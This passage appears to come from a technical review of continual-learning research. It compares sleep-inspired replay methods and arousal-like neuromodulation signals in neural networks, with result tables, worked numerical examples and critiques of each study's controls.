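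Brain-inspired replay, which Gido van de Ven, Hava Siegelmann and Andreas Tolias published in 2020, has no sleep phase. Its generator works while the network learns, as in ordinary generative replay, but instead of images it produces the internal features that images evoke partway through the network, which are easier to imitate. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) re-tested both methods on class-incremental CIFAR-100. Ordinary generative replay reached 7.9%, about the same as sequential training, while brain-inspired replay reached 21.0% with a network of similar size and 27.9% with one about ten times larger. This improvement came from changing what the network replays, while replay still took place during learning.

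A saved copy of the old classifier labels generated examples, so they can keep a network close to what that copy could do, but they add no information about skills the copy had already lost. More replay during a later sleep phase therefore can't repair much unless the examples come from another source.

### Moving all the rehearsal into sleep

SIESTA (Harun, Gallardo and colleagues, 2023) does no rehearsal while awake. In its setting, the network receives n labelled examples, one at a time, during each wake phase and may store b bits. During each sleep phase, it may make at most m updates, each a backward pass on a single example. The network can be tested at any moment while awake and is never told which task an input belongs to.

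The cap on m separates this setting from most class-incremental work, in which a method can train on each group of classes for as long as it likes. DyTox, one of the most accurate methods in their comparison, makes more than 500 updates for every new example. SIESTA makes about 11. It works as follows:

1. Before continual learning begins, the network learns visual features from the first 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, without using their labels. Its first eight layers, which hold about 2% of its weights, then stay fixed.
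2. While the network is awake, each new image passes through the fixed layers, and SIESTA stores a compressed copy of the resulting features with the label. The only weights that change are the output weights of the image's own class, **f**, which become a running average: **f** ← (c**f** + **z**) / (c + 1). Here **z** is the image's feature vector at the last layer before the output, and c is the number of earlier images of that class.
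3. During sleep, SIESTA draws equal numbers of stored examples from every class, reconstructs their features, and trains all the layers above the fixed ones by gradient descent until it has used its m updates.

Suppose the network has seen three images of a class, and the class's weights are (0.6, 0.3). If the next image of that class has features (1.0, 0.7), the weights become (0.7, 0.4). No other class's weights change, so learning a class this way cannot overwrite another one, although the network can still mistake images of an older class for a new one. To classify an image, the network chooses the class whose weights point in the direction closest to the image's features.

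The main test used all of ImageNet, with 100 new classes before each sleep and 1.28 million updates per sleep. Harun and colleagues gave the competing continual learners almost the same total number of updates and the same pretrained network. ER rehearses raw images. REMIND stores compressed features exactly as SIESTA does but rehearses them whenever a new example arrives. DER, which has nothing to do with DER++, adds a new copy of the feature layers for each group of classes. Accuracy is top-5, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses:

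| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Updates (millions) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 63.92 | 11.53 | 19.59 |
| DER | 70.15 | 12.43 | 20.99 |
| REMIND | 74.31 | 11.53 | 2.02 |
| SIESTA | 83.59 | 11.53 | 2.02 |
| Joint training from scratch | 83.31 | 768.70 | 192.87 |

SIESTA matched the performance of a network that trained on all the data at once and used 67 times as many updates. SIESTA trained in 2.4 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.9 hours with larger batches, while REMIND took 8.1 hours. These times exclude pretraining.

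REMIND is the most informative comparison for SIESTA because it had the same stored features and the same number of updates. Moving rehearsal into sleep seems to add 9.3 points, of which about 5.4 reflect better retention when classes arrive in sequence. The other 3.9 or so reflect more efficient learning in general, because SIESTA also beat REMIND, 83.45% to 79.52%, when the images arrived in random order, which causes no forgetting.

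The two methods differ in more than timing. SIESTA trains in batches of 64 and raises and then lowers its learning rate within each sleep phase, which is hard for a learner that must update after every example. It also balances the classes, though this probably matters little on ImageNet, where most of the sampling rules that Harun and colleagues tried performed about equally well. A sleep phase may help simply because it lets a network train conventionally for a while.

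To check that compressed features were not responsible for SIESTA's advantage, the experiments included a version that stores 130,000 raw images. It reached 71.86%, compared with 63.92% for ER, which uses about as much memory. This is further evidence for rehearsing in blocks, and it doesn't depend on how the examples are stored.

SIESTA's match with joint training is less impressive given how much data it stored. The reported memory figures imply that its 2 GB held features for nearly all of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. When it stored only 130,000 examples, its accuracy fell to 70.14%, level with DER, though DER needed ten times as many parameters. SIESTA shows that a network can avoid forgetting with little computation if it keeps a compact record of almost everything it has seen, but the result is weaker for a learner that has to discard most of its past data. The match also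 held only without data augmentation, which alters or blends examples to make training more varied. With augmentation and five times the updates, SIESTA rose to 87.00%, but joint training did significantly better.

Accuracy rose by an average of 4.25 points from just before to just after each sleep phase. Longer sleep helped, with diminishing returns, but more frequent sleep did not. A network that slept after every 50 classes made more updates in total than one that slept after every 100, yet did worse after sleep. Harun and colleagues suspect that each sleep phase disturbs the weights a little, so frequent sleep gradually erodes old memories.

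### A short sleep at the end

Much less sleep can also have a large effect. *Online Continual Learning via Spiking Neural Networks with Sleep Enhanced Latent Replay* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses spiking networks, whose pulses let each feature be stored in a single bit. The network trains once on the data for each pair of classes while rehearsing stored features. After the last task, it has one sleep phase, which makes five passes through the stored features with random noise added.

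On split CIFAR-10, adding a sleep phase raised the final accuracy of experience replay (ER) from 36.0% to 66.1% with 200 stored examples, and from 47.5% to 69.4% with 500. The sleep phase required little training. Five passes through 200 examples make 1,000 updates, compared with 50,000 for a single pass through the CIFAR-10 training images.

Lin and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS, versions of the two image sets that record changes in brightness as a stream of events. The figures are final accuracies in per cent:

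| Version | N-MNIST | CIFAR10-DVS |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal of stored inputs | 83.61 | 42.10 |
| Rehearsal of stored features | 82.28 | 41.50 |
| Stored features and sleep | 87.93 | 54.60 |
| Stored features, sleep and noise | 93.60 | 57.60 |

The network's errors explain why so few updates were enough. Without sleep, it chose one of the two newest classes close to 80% of the time, compared with about 20% for a balanced classifier. Sleep reduced this to 57%, and noise reduced it to 30%. While the network is awake, each training batch contains both new data and replayed examples, so the newest classes appear far more often than any other. The stored examples contain the classes in roughly equal numbers, so a few passes through them correct the imbalance. Other researchers use the same step without reference to sleep and call it balanced fine-tuning.

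Lin and colleagues first trained the feature layers on half the examples of every class, including classes introduced only later, and then froze those layers. Forgetting could therefore occur only in the classifier on top. They also added noise only during sleep, so the experiment can't show whether noise would help ordinary waking rehearsal as much.

### Two networks that teach each other

Smith and colleagues' 4MAS system gets around the weakness of generated examples by using two networks, which they call hemispheres. Each hemisphere can generate and classify images, and each keeps a small store of real examples, usually 50. The left favours stability, with a generator that stays close to typical examples and a bias towards older classes. The right generates more varied examples and has no such bias.

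While awake, each hemisphere trains on the new data and on its own stored and generated examples. During sleep, each trains on the other's stored and generated examples, at about a tenth of the waking learning rate. The exchange matters because one hemisphere's examples may contain information the other has lost. To classify an image, the system uses the more confident hemisphere's answer.

On split Fashion MNIST, 4MAS reached 84.9% with sleep and 74.0% without it. Brain-inspired replay scored 74.6% and ordinary generative replay scored 74.5%, so 4MAS's entire advantage over them came from the sleep phase. Without sleep, the two hemispheres together did no better than the better one alone. Sleep seems to put their confidence on a common scale, which makes it possible to choose well between them.

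Smith and colleagues removed sleep by setting its learning rate to zero, which removed both the exchange between the hemispheres and the additional training. To separate their effects, one could let the hemispheres exchange examples while awake, or give each the same number of extra updates on its own examples.

In their tests with different amounts of storage, accuracy with no stored examples was 63.2% without sleep and 73.4% with it. As the store grew towards 1,000 examples, accuracy with sleep rose to 81.3%, but the gain from sleep shrank to less than one point. Tadros and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added noise-driven sleep to iCaRL. In both cases, the network may have little left to recover once it has enough real examples of the old classes.

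Results on CIFAR-100 were closer. 4MAS reached 29.3% and brain-inspired replay 27.9%, both with about 140 million parameters, against 51.9% for joint training. Smith and colleagues enlarged the 4MAS store to 4,000 examples for this result, while brain-inspired replay stores none, so some or all of the 1.4-point lead may come from the stored images. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, plain rehearsal with 10,000 stored images reached 37.6% on the same benchmark. With smaller networks of about 14 million parameters, 4MAS scored 13.2%, below the 21.0% for brain-inspired replay.

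4MAS forgot much less than brain-inspired replay on CIFAR-100, with backward transfer of −25.8 points compared with −52.9. This was partly because 4MAS had learned less to begin with. Final accuracy and backward transfer together imply that average accuracy on a task just after learning it was roughly 50% for 4MAS and 75% for brain-inspired replay.

### What do the REM-like images contribute?

SIESTA and 4MAS each have a single kind of sleep. Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning, or WSCL, has an NREM stage and a REM stage with different data. Sorrenti, Pennisi and colleagues (2024), in *Wake-Sleep Consolidated Learning*, designed it as an addition to existing rehearsal methods, whose loss function it borrows. For each new task it goes through three stages:

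1. In the wake stage, WSCL puts 5,000 examples of the new task into a short-term memory. It then trains several copies of the network for one pass through the new data and some older examples. Each copy has a different number of its early layers frozen, and WSCL chooses the number that fits the data best. Once frozen, a layer stays frozen for all later tasks.
2. In the NREM stage, the unfrozen layers train on the short-term memory together with a long-term memory of a few hundred examples from earlier tasks. Some of the new examples also move into the long-term memory.
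3. In the REM stage, the same layers train on labelled images from a separate dataset whose classes have nothing to do with the tasks. These images stand in for dreams.

During sleep, NREM batches alternate with REM batches for ten passes. The freezing protects older features and reduces computation. As a result, WSCL made 2% to 17% fewer weight updates than the host method alone, so more training does not explain its results.

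Sorrenti and colleagues added WSCL to three replay methods, ER, DER++ and ER-ACE. ER-ACE is a form of ER that changes the loss so that new classes interfere less with older ones. The table shows average class-incremental accuracy in per cent, without and with WSCL, when the long-term memory held 200 images. The Tiny ImageNet tasks used 100 of that dataset's 200 classes, and FG-ImageNet has 100 animal classes.

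| Host method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, 100 classes | FG-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 48.76 → 51.86 | 16.25 → 18.81 | 4.23 → 6.01 |
| DER++ | 57.35 → 63.97 | 16.62 → 23.70 | 5.95 → 6.48 |
| ER-ACE | 59.98 → 71.15 | 27.81 → 35.68 | 9.42 → 12.51 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by between half a point and 11 points. Forgetting usually fell, but on CIFAR-10, DER++ forgot slightly more with WSCL than without it (35.5 points against 31.2). Its final accuracy was still higher, so the network must have learned the new tasks better.

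Sorrenti and colleagues identified the source of the improvement by leaving out one stage at a time, using ER-ACE on Tiny ImageNet with 200 stored images. Forward transfer measures, in points of accuracy, how much earlier learning helps with a new task.

| Version | Final accuracy (%) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE alone | 27.81 | −0.73 |
| Wake | 4.70 | −0.93 |
| Wake and NREM | 27.61 | −0.67 |
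| Wake and REM | 25.68 | 11.89 |
| Wake, NREM and REM | 35.68 | 8.60 |

In Sorrenti and colleagues' results for ER-ACE alone, the whole gain of about eight points appeared only after the REM stage added the outside images. Wake and NREM together scored 0.2 points below the host method, so freezing layers and moving rehearsal into a separate stage did not improve accuracy. These results suggest that the two sleep stages do not contribute equally, although Sorrenti and colleagues conclude that they do.

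The dream images add a lot of data. For Tiny ImageNet, they were the dataset's other 100 classes, with 500 labelled images each, which doubled the number of training images. A network usually learns better visual features from twice as many photographs, whether or not it has a sleep phase. The forward transfer fits this explanation, because general features would help with tasks the network has not yet seen. So does the finding that WSCL still beat its host when the dream images were noisy or had a sixth of their normal resolution, since blurred photographs still contain shapes and textures.

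WSCL may nevertheless be a good way to use outside images, since it improved on the host method even with about 70% of them removed. Sorrenti and colleagues also replaced the images with a generator's output and saw no significant change, but the generator had learned from the same outside images. Their ablation doesn't include a host method that gets the same extra data without sleep, for example by pretraining on the outside images or mixing them into its ordinary batches. Without that comparison, the extra data explain the gain at least as plausibly as the REM stage does.

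Sorrenti and colleagues based their three stages on a 2022 model by Nicolas Deperrois and colleagues, whose REM stage is closer to ordinary dreaming. That model learns from natural images without labels. Its NREM stage replays degraded versions of stored memories, which made the model's internal features more robust. Its REM stage combines memories into new images and improves them by training the network that generates them against one that learns to tell them from real images. This stage was essential for learning features that distinguish kinds of objects. The experiment is evidence that different kinds of offline training can shape different properties of what a network learns. It did not test retention, because the model didn't learn a sequence of tasks.

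### Adding synaptic downscaling

In *Continual learning benefits from multiple sleep stages*, Robinson, Lau and colleagues (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-100 in a sequence of tasks, with a three-part sleep phase. NREM replayed exact stored examples, REM replayed examples from a generator, and synaptic downscaling weakened the connections. The network did best with all three, reaching higher accuracy during training and forgetting less in later tasks, though some forgetting remained.

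Stronger downscaling protected the earliest tasks better and helped the network recover them during later training, but it made new tasks harder to learn. Intermediate amounts gave the highest overall accuracy. The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis would suggest that downscaling helps new learning rather than harming it.

Shrinking all connections uniformly would not by itself favour old tasks over new ones. If downscaling helps the early tasks, it probably does so in combination with replay, which can rebuild the connections that older examples need after sleep has weakened the whole network. Robinson and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about downscaling combined with replay, not downscaling alone.

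Exact replay needs stored images, generative replay needs a trained generator, and downscaling needs neither. A network with all three has more material to train on than a network with only one, so its higher accuracy does not show that each stage contributes independently when resources are equal.

### NREM and REM with the amount of training held fixed

*Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) includes some of the strictest controls on offline training, although its networks are tiny. The simulated units oscillate, and each unit's phase, meaning its timing relative to the others, carries the information. The connections between units learn by a local rule. While the agent is awake, a connection between two units that oscillate in step acquires a temporary tag. A global signal, such as a reward, turns tags into small weight changes.

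During the NREM stage, the network receives no input. Short bursts turn the remaining tags into lasting changes while all the weights decay slightly. In the REM stage, the network uses its own weights to reconstruct and vary earlier experience, then learns from the result.

The simplest control tested whether NREM helps only by adding updates. In a task that linked cues to targets, the NREM stage improved retention by 12.7%. When Trappe repeated the stage with the same number and size of updates but shuffled the units' phases at every step, retention improved by only 6.9%. So roughly half the benefit came from making the updates at all, and the rest depended on the timing relations the network had learned while awake.

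Trappe applied similar controls to REM in a set of small mazes. The agent trained from starting points in one part of each maze, and REM replay raised its success rate for those starting points from 43.0% to 88.5%. An agent that waited for the same length of time did no better than one that never slept, and neither did one that replayed without changing its weights. Shuffling the phases during replay reduced success from untrained starting points to 8.8%, compared with 54.1% for an agent that had no sleep. Offline updates can therefore make performance worse when the replay is corrupted.

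Replay from the weights still did worse than replay from storage. Dyna-Q, a standard method that records every step the agent takes and trains on the records, reached nearly 100% from the familiar starting points and 91.6% from the others.

Only one of the experiments set an old skill against a new one that contradicts it. A network of ten units learned which action to take for each of two inputs, and the correct actions then switched repeatedly. Trappe measured how quickly the network recovered:

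| Sleep between learning periods | Trials to recover |
|---|---|
| None | 313 |
| REM only | 288 |
| NREM, then REM | about 308 |

REM alone saved 25 trials, or 8%, but adding NREM removed most of that saving. A comparison with a version of the combined sleep that had no replay but was matched for computation indicated that replay produced the benefit. In this experiment, networks with phase-shuffled replay did as well as those with ordinary sleep. Trappe attributes this to a flaw in the control, which left the connections from the inputs mostly intact.

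In another test, the agent explored a maze before it contained any reward and then had to find a goal. When the reward first appeared, agents with REM alone succeeded 39.4% of the time, agents with both sleep stages 32.3%, and agents without sleep 6.5%. The difference between the two sleep conditions is small compared with the variation in each, which was more than 11 points either way. Shuffling the phases reduced success to 3.9%.

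These results favour REM over NREM, but the two stages also replayed different material. In the reversal task, 90% of the REM replay came from older patterns, while NREM strengthened whatever the network had tagged most recently, including the new rule that conflicted with the old one. The comparison is therefore partly between old and recent material. Neuroscience News' *During Sleep, One Brain Region Teaches Another* describes a model of the hippocampus and neocortex with the same split. In its NREM stage, the hippocampus helps the neocortex reinstate recent memories, and in its REM stage, the neocortex explores older ones on its own. Alternating the two stages lets the model learn continually without severe forgetting. If the age of the replayed memories is what matters, an algorithm could get the same effect from a single sleep stage that chooses its examples well.

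The best-controlled evidence on NREM-like replay of stored examples is mixed. SIESTA beat REMIND by a wide margin with the same stored features and the same number of updates, but the NREM stage of WSCL did not improve its host method. The two results are compatible if sleep helps mainly when updates are scarce. In SIESTA's main test, REMIND had about ten updates for each new image. When Harun and colleagues added augmentation and gave SIESTA five times as many updates, its lead over REMIND fell from 9.3 points to 4.0. WSCL's host methods trained for ten passes through each task, so they may have had less to gain from a better schedule.

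The case for REM-like stages is weaker because each one in these studies adds its own source of training data. WSCL uses a second dataset, Robinson and colleagues' network uses a generator, and 4MAS uses the output of another network. A fair test would give waking rehearsal the same outside images or generated examples and the same number of updates, but none of the three studies reports such a comparison. Trappe's controls come closest because they fix the amount of training, but they use networks of at most a few hundred units that reconstruct past experience from their weights.

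## Can an arousal-like signal protect earlier learning?

An arousal-like signal can reduce the temporary loss of old skills when a network starts a new task, but there is little evidence that it protects those skills by itself. Unlike a sleep phase, which interrupts learning and changes what the network trains on, the signal works during learning by changing how strongly the network responds or how fast its weights change, and it needs no stored examples. Most experiments have measured how quickly a network adapts to something new, which it can do well while forgetting everything it learned before.

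### Where the signal enters the network

Researchers build arousal into networks in three main ways:

- As gain, a signal g multiplies a unit's total input. The unit's output becomes f(g × Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ), where f is its activation function.
- As a multiplier on the learning rate, a signal m leaves the output alone and scales the weight changes: w ← w − mγ ∂L/∂w, where γ is the ordinary learning rate.
- As a switch, a signal r scales how strongly the units of a recurrent network drive one another, compared with outside input. Each unit's activity follows τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + r Σⱼ Wᵢⱼφ(xⱼ) + Iᵢ. Here I is the outside input, φ is an S-shaped activation function and τ sets how quickly activity changes. With a small r the network follows its input, and with a large r it runs on what its weights W have stored.

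Gain and the learning rate are easy to confuse, because raising gain also changes how fast a network learns. Take one unit with a weight of 0.5, an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Its output is g × w, its target is 2, and its loss is half the squared error. The weight then changes by 0.1 × g × (2 − gw). One update gives:

| | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 1, learning rate × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output before the update | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
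| Weight after the update | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Output after the update | 0.65 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Output once the signal fades | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

Doubling the gain doubles the output before any weight changes. Each update then moves the output four times as far for the same error (0.4 per unit of error, compared with 0.1 at a gain of 1), because gain affects both the output and the gradient. Most of the total change in output disappears when the gain returns to 1. Quadrupling the learning rate also makes the update four times as large, but all of that change is permanent.

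### Adapting faster without remembering more

A signal at a task switch might indicate that something has changed, help the network learn the new task faster, or preserve its skill at old tasks. The two-weight network from the first section shows that the first two can happen without the third. If a perfect detector detects the switch from task A to task B and raises the gain or the learning rate, the weight w₁ reaches 0 sooner, but once the signal fades, the output on A has fallen as far as it would have without it.

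A single number for the whole network does not indicate which weights matter to earlier tasks. Larger networks have many weight settings that solve a task, and step size can affect which one training reaches. A global signal might therefore help larger networks more than it helps the toy network, but this needs to be tested.

### Raising gain when the network is uncertain

The most direct test of gain comes from Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*. They model the bursts of noradrenaline that accompany surprise. Their algorithm, NGM-SGD, does the following for each batch of examples:

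1. The network classifies the batch with every modulated weight multiplied by the current gain g.
2. Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights.
3. The algorithm measures uncertainty as the entropy of the network's output probabilities, H = −Σ π log π. This is 0 when the network is certain and about 1.4 when it is guessing among four classes.
4. The gain changes to g ← dg + (1 − d) + ηH. The setting d controls how slowly gain returns to its resting value of 1, and η controls how strongly uncertainty raises it.

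The split MNIST experiments used d = 0.9 and η = 0.4. If the entropy stayed at 0.5, the gain would rise from 1 to 1.2 after one update and 1.38 after two, and eventually settle at 3. By the same reasoning as in the one-unit example, the effective weights would then move nine times as far for the same gradient. As the network becomes more certain, the gain falls and learning slows again.

The experiments used joint training, in which the network keeps access to all earlier data. On split MNIST, for example, it trained first on the digits 0 and 1, then on 0 to 3, and so on. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues tested the network on the first task after every update and compared their method with plain gradient descent and two other standard optimisers, momentum and Adam. Momentum moves the weights partly in the direction of recent updates, and Adam also adjusts the step size for each weight.

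The table shows the stability gap, measured as the largest drop in first-task accuracy after each switch, as a percentage of the accuracy just before the switch. Each figure is an average over the switches and five runs. In Domain CIFAR-100, every task has the same 20 broad categories, but the kinds of object in each category change between tasks.

| | NGM-SGD | Plain | Momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
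| Split MNIST | 1.7 | 3.4 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | 13.4 | 24.1 | 42.5 | 31.0 |
| Split Mini-ImageNet | 30.0 | 33.2 | 40.9 | 38.4 |
| Rotated MNIST | 5.4 | 5.3 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 22.4 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 25.6 |

The effect was largest when two MNIST classes became four. Adam lost 88% of its accuracy on the first two digits, and momentum lost nearly all of it. Plain gradient descent lost 10% and NGM-SGD lost 2.8%. Later switches caused smaller drops because each new pair was a smaller addition to the classes the network had already learned.

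Plain gradient descent also did well, so momentum seems to cause much of the gap. When a task changes, momentum keeps pushing the weights in a direction that suited the previous data. Clearing the optimiser's accumulated history at each switch often helped, but it requires knowing when the switch happens. On CIFAR-10, these resets cut momentum's gap from 42.5% to 23.0%, still well above NGM-SGD's 13.4%. But on Domain CIFAR-100, momentum with resets had a slightly smaller gap than NGM-SGD (21.4% against 22.4%).

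The tuning favours NGM-SGD. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues chose its gain settings on CIFAR-10 for both small gaps and accuracy, but chose every optimiser's learning rate for accuracy alone. They also adjusted η for each dataset. Tuning the other optimisers for small gaps might have narrowed the difference.

Experiments on split MNIST removed parts of the method to test whether gain does more than speed up learning. Without the response to uncertainty, or without any carry-over of gain from one update to the next, the dips were small but the network learned new digits less well. Another version used the same signal to scale the learning rate instead of the outputs, multiplying the rate by g² so that the steps were equally large. This network learned the new digits better but had the largest average gap of all the versions. The protection therefore depends on an effect of gain that a higher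 learning rate does not reproduce.

They suggest that gain flattens the loss, so that a step of a given size does less damage to old tasks. In their derivation, curvature with respect to the stored weights, w, is g² times curvature with respect to the effective weights, gw, where g is the gain. But both describe the same surface, so the formula does not show that the surface becomes flatter when gain rises. Their measurements are better evidence. After the first task switch on split MNIST, the curvature of the first task's loss rose for every optimiser, but by much less for NGM-SGD than for momentum or Adam.

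In the MNIST networks, gain cannot directly change the network's answers. The algorithm gives every hidden and output unit the same gain, the units have no biases, and their activation function leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Raising the gain therefore multiplies all ten outputs by the same factor, so the largest stays the largest. Gain still changes the network's confidence, which changes the errors that drive learning. Any benefit to accuracy must come from the resulting differences in weight changes.

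These experiments show a smaller temporary drop in accuracy, but they don't show that permanent forgetting was reduced. A network that can train on all the old data throughout is unlikely to forget it permanently, and accuracy at the end of each task was similar for all the optimisers. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues designed the test this way to isolate the stability gap.

They also tried NGM-SGD with experience replay instead of joint training. Its performance generally dipped less than that of the other methods, though Adam scored better on Domain CIFAR-100. With only about 1,000 stored examples on the harder benchmarks, the lasting loss of performance could be larger than the temporary one. Gain can help a network make better use of old examples, but there is no sign that it can replace them.

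### Letting a network learn its own signals

In NGM-SGD, the designers decide what raises the gain and by how much. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network to control the first. This controller receives the current input and a short description of each unit, including its position and recent activity. It sends four signals to every unit.

Two of these signals mix fast and slow weights. The main network's weights θ learn by gradient descent, and a second copy φ follows them slowly: φ ← βφ + (1 − β)θ, with β close to 1. The weights that the unit actually uses are

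w = aθ + cφ

where a and c come from the controller. If θ is 0.8 and φ is 0.4, then a = 1 and c = 0 give a weight of 0.8, while a = 0.25 and c = 0.5 give 0.4. The third signal sets how the unit responds to negative input, and the fourth adds a constant to its output. Gradient descent trains the controller together with the main network, with no need to know where tasks begin.

When a new task began, the loss jumped and the controller's internal activity rose, while the average size of the signal a fell sharply, so the network relied less on its fast weights just after a switch. This is nearly the opposite of a burst of gain, which would strengthen the response. The signal c, which brings in the slow weights, stayed at zero for much of training. It began to rise around epoch 300, when accuracy had started to slip, and accuracy then recovered. The timing is consistent with the slow weights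 having helped, but does not prove it.

The main benchmarks measure plasticity, the ability to keep learning, which many networks lose over a long series of tasks. In Random Label CIFAR-10, each task assigns new arbitrary labels to images, and the network has to memorise them. NeuMoSync averaged 64.7% across tasks, compared with 38.2% for the best competing method listed, which resets little-used units. A network could score well on this test without remembering any earlier task.

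Razavi Rohani and colleagues also measured how quickly a network relearned earlier tasks, averaging its accuracy over the first part of training, up to a fifth of the usual number of steps. On Random Label CIFAR-10, NeuMoSync scored 10.7% when it started from random weights, 16.1% on new tasks after earlier training, and 18.9% on tasks it had already seen. Of the 8.2-point advantage on old tasks over starting from random weights, 5.4 points therefore came from the network having become better at learning in general. The remaining 2.8 points may reflect traces of the old tasks.

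A separate experiment did measure retention, with a buffer of 4,000 stored examples. The table gives final average accuracy on earlier tasks in per cent. The HAT method learns which units to reserve for each task.

| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 | Split Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 63.0 | 61.6 | 7.4 | 32.2 |
| HAT | 22.2 | 58.4 | 25.0 | 51.6 |
| NeuMoSync and ER | 64.0 | 66.5 | 18.9 | 41.0 |

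NeuMoSync added 1 to 11.5 points to replay with the same buffer. This is the best evidence among these studies that an arousal-like system can improve retention, but it has two weaknesses. First, NeuMoSync initially learned the later tasks much better, so it had more to remember. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy over the last quarter of the tasks was 95.7% for NeuMoSync and 37.9% for ER. Second, the slow copy of the weights could account for some of the improvement, since averaging weights over time can preserve old learning with or without a controller. The comparison doesn't include a network that has the slow copy but fixed signals.

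In other experiments, Razavi Rohani and colleagues did test whether the controller matters for plasticity. When they removed it and let each unit learn its own fixed signals, performance dropped sharply. A controller that used the same parameters for every unit scored 64.7% on Random Label CIFAR-10, compared with 47.5% for one that did not. Coordinating the units therefore seems to help a network keep learning, although the signals differ from unit to unit and are far richer than a single level of arousal.

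### Two kinds of uncertainty

Arousal could affect an agent's choices as well as its learning. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana et al., 2024) builds on Kenji Doya's proposal that each of four neuromodulators controls one quantity in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In Doya's scheme, acetylcholine sets the learning rate, noradrenaline sets how random the agent's choices are, dopamine signals the difference between expected and actual reward, and serotonin sets how much the agent values distant rewards.

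Lee and colleagues combine this with a theory by Peter Dayan and Angela Yu, who distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the ordinary randomness of the world, such as day-to-day variation in the weather. Unexpected uncertainty is the extra surprise that comes when the world itself has changed. If A stands for the expected kind and E for the unexpected kind, their agent uses

learning rate = E / (E + A)

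β = 1 / (average of E over the possible actions)

and chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the reward it expects from a. With a high β it nearly always takes the best-looking action, and with a low β it tries others more often.

Suppose two actions have expected rewards of 1 and 0.5, and both have an E of 0.1 and an A of 0.9. The learning rate is then 0.1 and β is 10, so the agent takes the better action more than 99% of the time. If the environment changes and E rises to 0.9, the learning rate becomes 0.5 and β falls to about 1.1, so the agent takes that action only 64% of the time. It learns faster from each reward and explores more until its uncertainty falls again.

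Lee and colleagues tested this on a five-armed bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among five options with random payouts. Every 500 steps there was a 40% chance that all the payouts would change. The agent estimated E from the disagreement among several copies of the learner, and A from the size of its recent prediction errors. Its learning rate and randomness rose after each change and then declined, as intended. It did worse than standard methods just after a change but better later on, and lost less reward overall. Versions given the true uncertainties did even better, so better estimates would probably improve the agent.

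The bandit experiment provides evidence that the agent can notice and adapt to change, but it doesn't measure retention. Each change brought newly drawn payouts, so the agent never needed its old estimates again. A higher learning rate after a change overwrites those estimates faster, so the agent would have to relearn the old payouts if they returned.

The two noradrenaline models also respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. In NGM-SGD, uncertainty raises gain, which makes the network's output probabilities more extreme. In the bandit agent, uncertainty lowers β, which makes the choice probabilities more even. The biological explanation may be that Lee and colleagues base their rule on the steady background level of noradrenaline, while NGM-SGD models its brief bursts. An engineer who wants to increase arousal in a network still has to choose which effect to copy.

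### Several neuromodulators at once

Mei and colleagues argue that Doya's scheme, which matches each neuromodulator to one setting, is too simple. They illustrate an alternative with a design for a spiking network in which dopamine and noradrenaline depend on each other. The network has to respond to the correct one of several sights and sounds without being told which it is, and the correct one changes from time to time.

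The design has three networks. The actor decides whether to respond. The critic predicts the reward, and the difference between predicted and actual reward acts as dopamine, which strengthens or weakens the connections that led to the decision. The third network predicts what usually happens. When its predictions start to fail, it releases a noradrenaline-like signal that makes neurons in the other two networks fire in bursts, so that their connections change more easily and the agent tries other actions.

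The interaction between noradrenaline and dopamine matters because the agent can learn from dopamine only about actions it takes. If the correct stimulus changes and the agent keeps making its old responses, dopamine has few successes to reinforce. The noradrenaline signal makes the agent try something else, and dopamine then strengthens whatever works. Mei and colleagues propose measuring this exploration by the entropy of the agent's actions. With two actions, the entropy is 1 bit when the agent chooses at random and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

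The case study is a design, with hypothesised performance curves instead of simulation results. The curves show faster adaptation after a change, but the proposed evaluation does not test whether the agent remembers an earlier rule. A simple extension would bring back an old rule after several others and compare how well the agent responds on the first few trials with and without the noradrenaline signal.

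### Switching between input and memory

Gain and learning rates change how strongly a network responds to its input. Arousal might also determine whether the network uses that input at all or runs on its own memories, as in Hasselmo's theory of acetylcholine. *A Hopfield Network Model of Neuromodulatory Arousal State* (Osman, Fox and Stern, 2024) presents the clearest model of this kind. It uses a continuous Hopfield network, whose units take graded values instead of only +1 or −1, and adds a parameter called recurrent gain. Higher arousal lowers recurrent gain, which weakens the units' influence on one another and lets outside input dominate.

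The basic equation for such a network, given for example in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics* (2026), is the switching formula above without r and I. A network that stores a single pattern shows what r does. Let p measure how strongly the activity matches the pattern, with negative values for its reverse. If φ is the hyperbolic tangent and the activity starts in line with the pattern, the equation reduces to

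τ dp/dt = −p + r tanh(p) + I

Starting from p = 2, the network settles as follows:

| Outside input | r = 2 (low arousal) | r = 0.5 (high arousal) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 0 |
| Weakly opposed to the pattern (I = −0.5) | 1.1 | −0.8 |

At low arousal, the network keeps the memory without any input, and even when input contradicts it. At high arousal, the memory fades unless input supports it, and opposing input reverses the activity. The weights are the same in both cases, so arousal changes only whether the network uses what they store.

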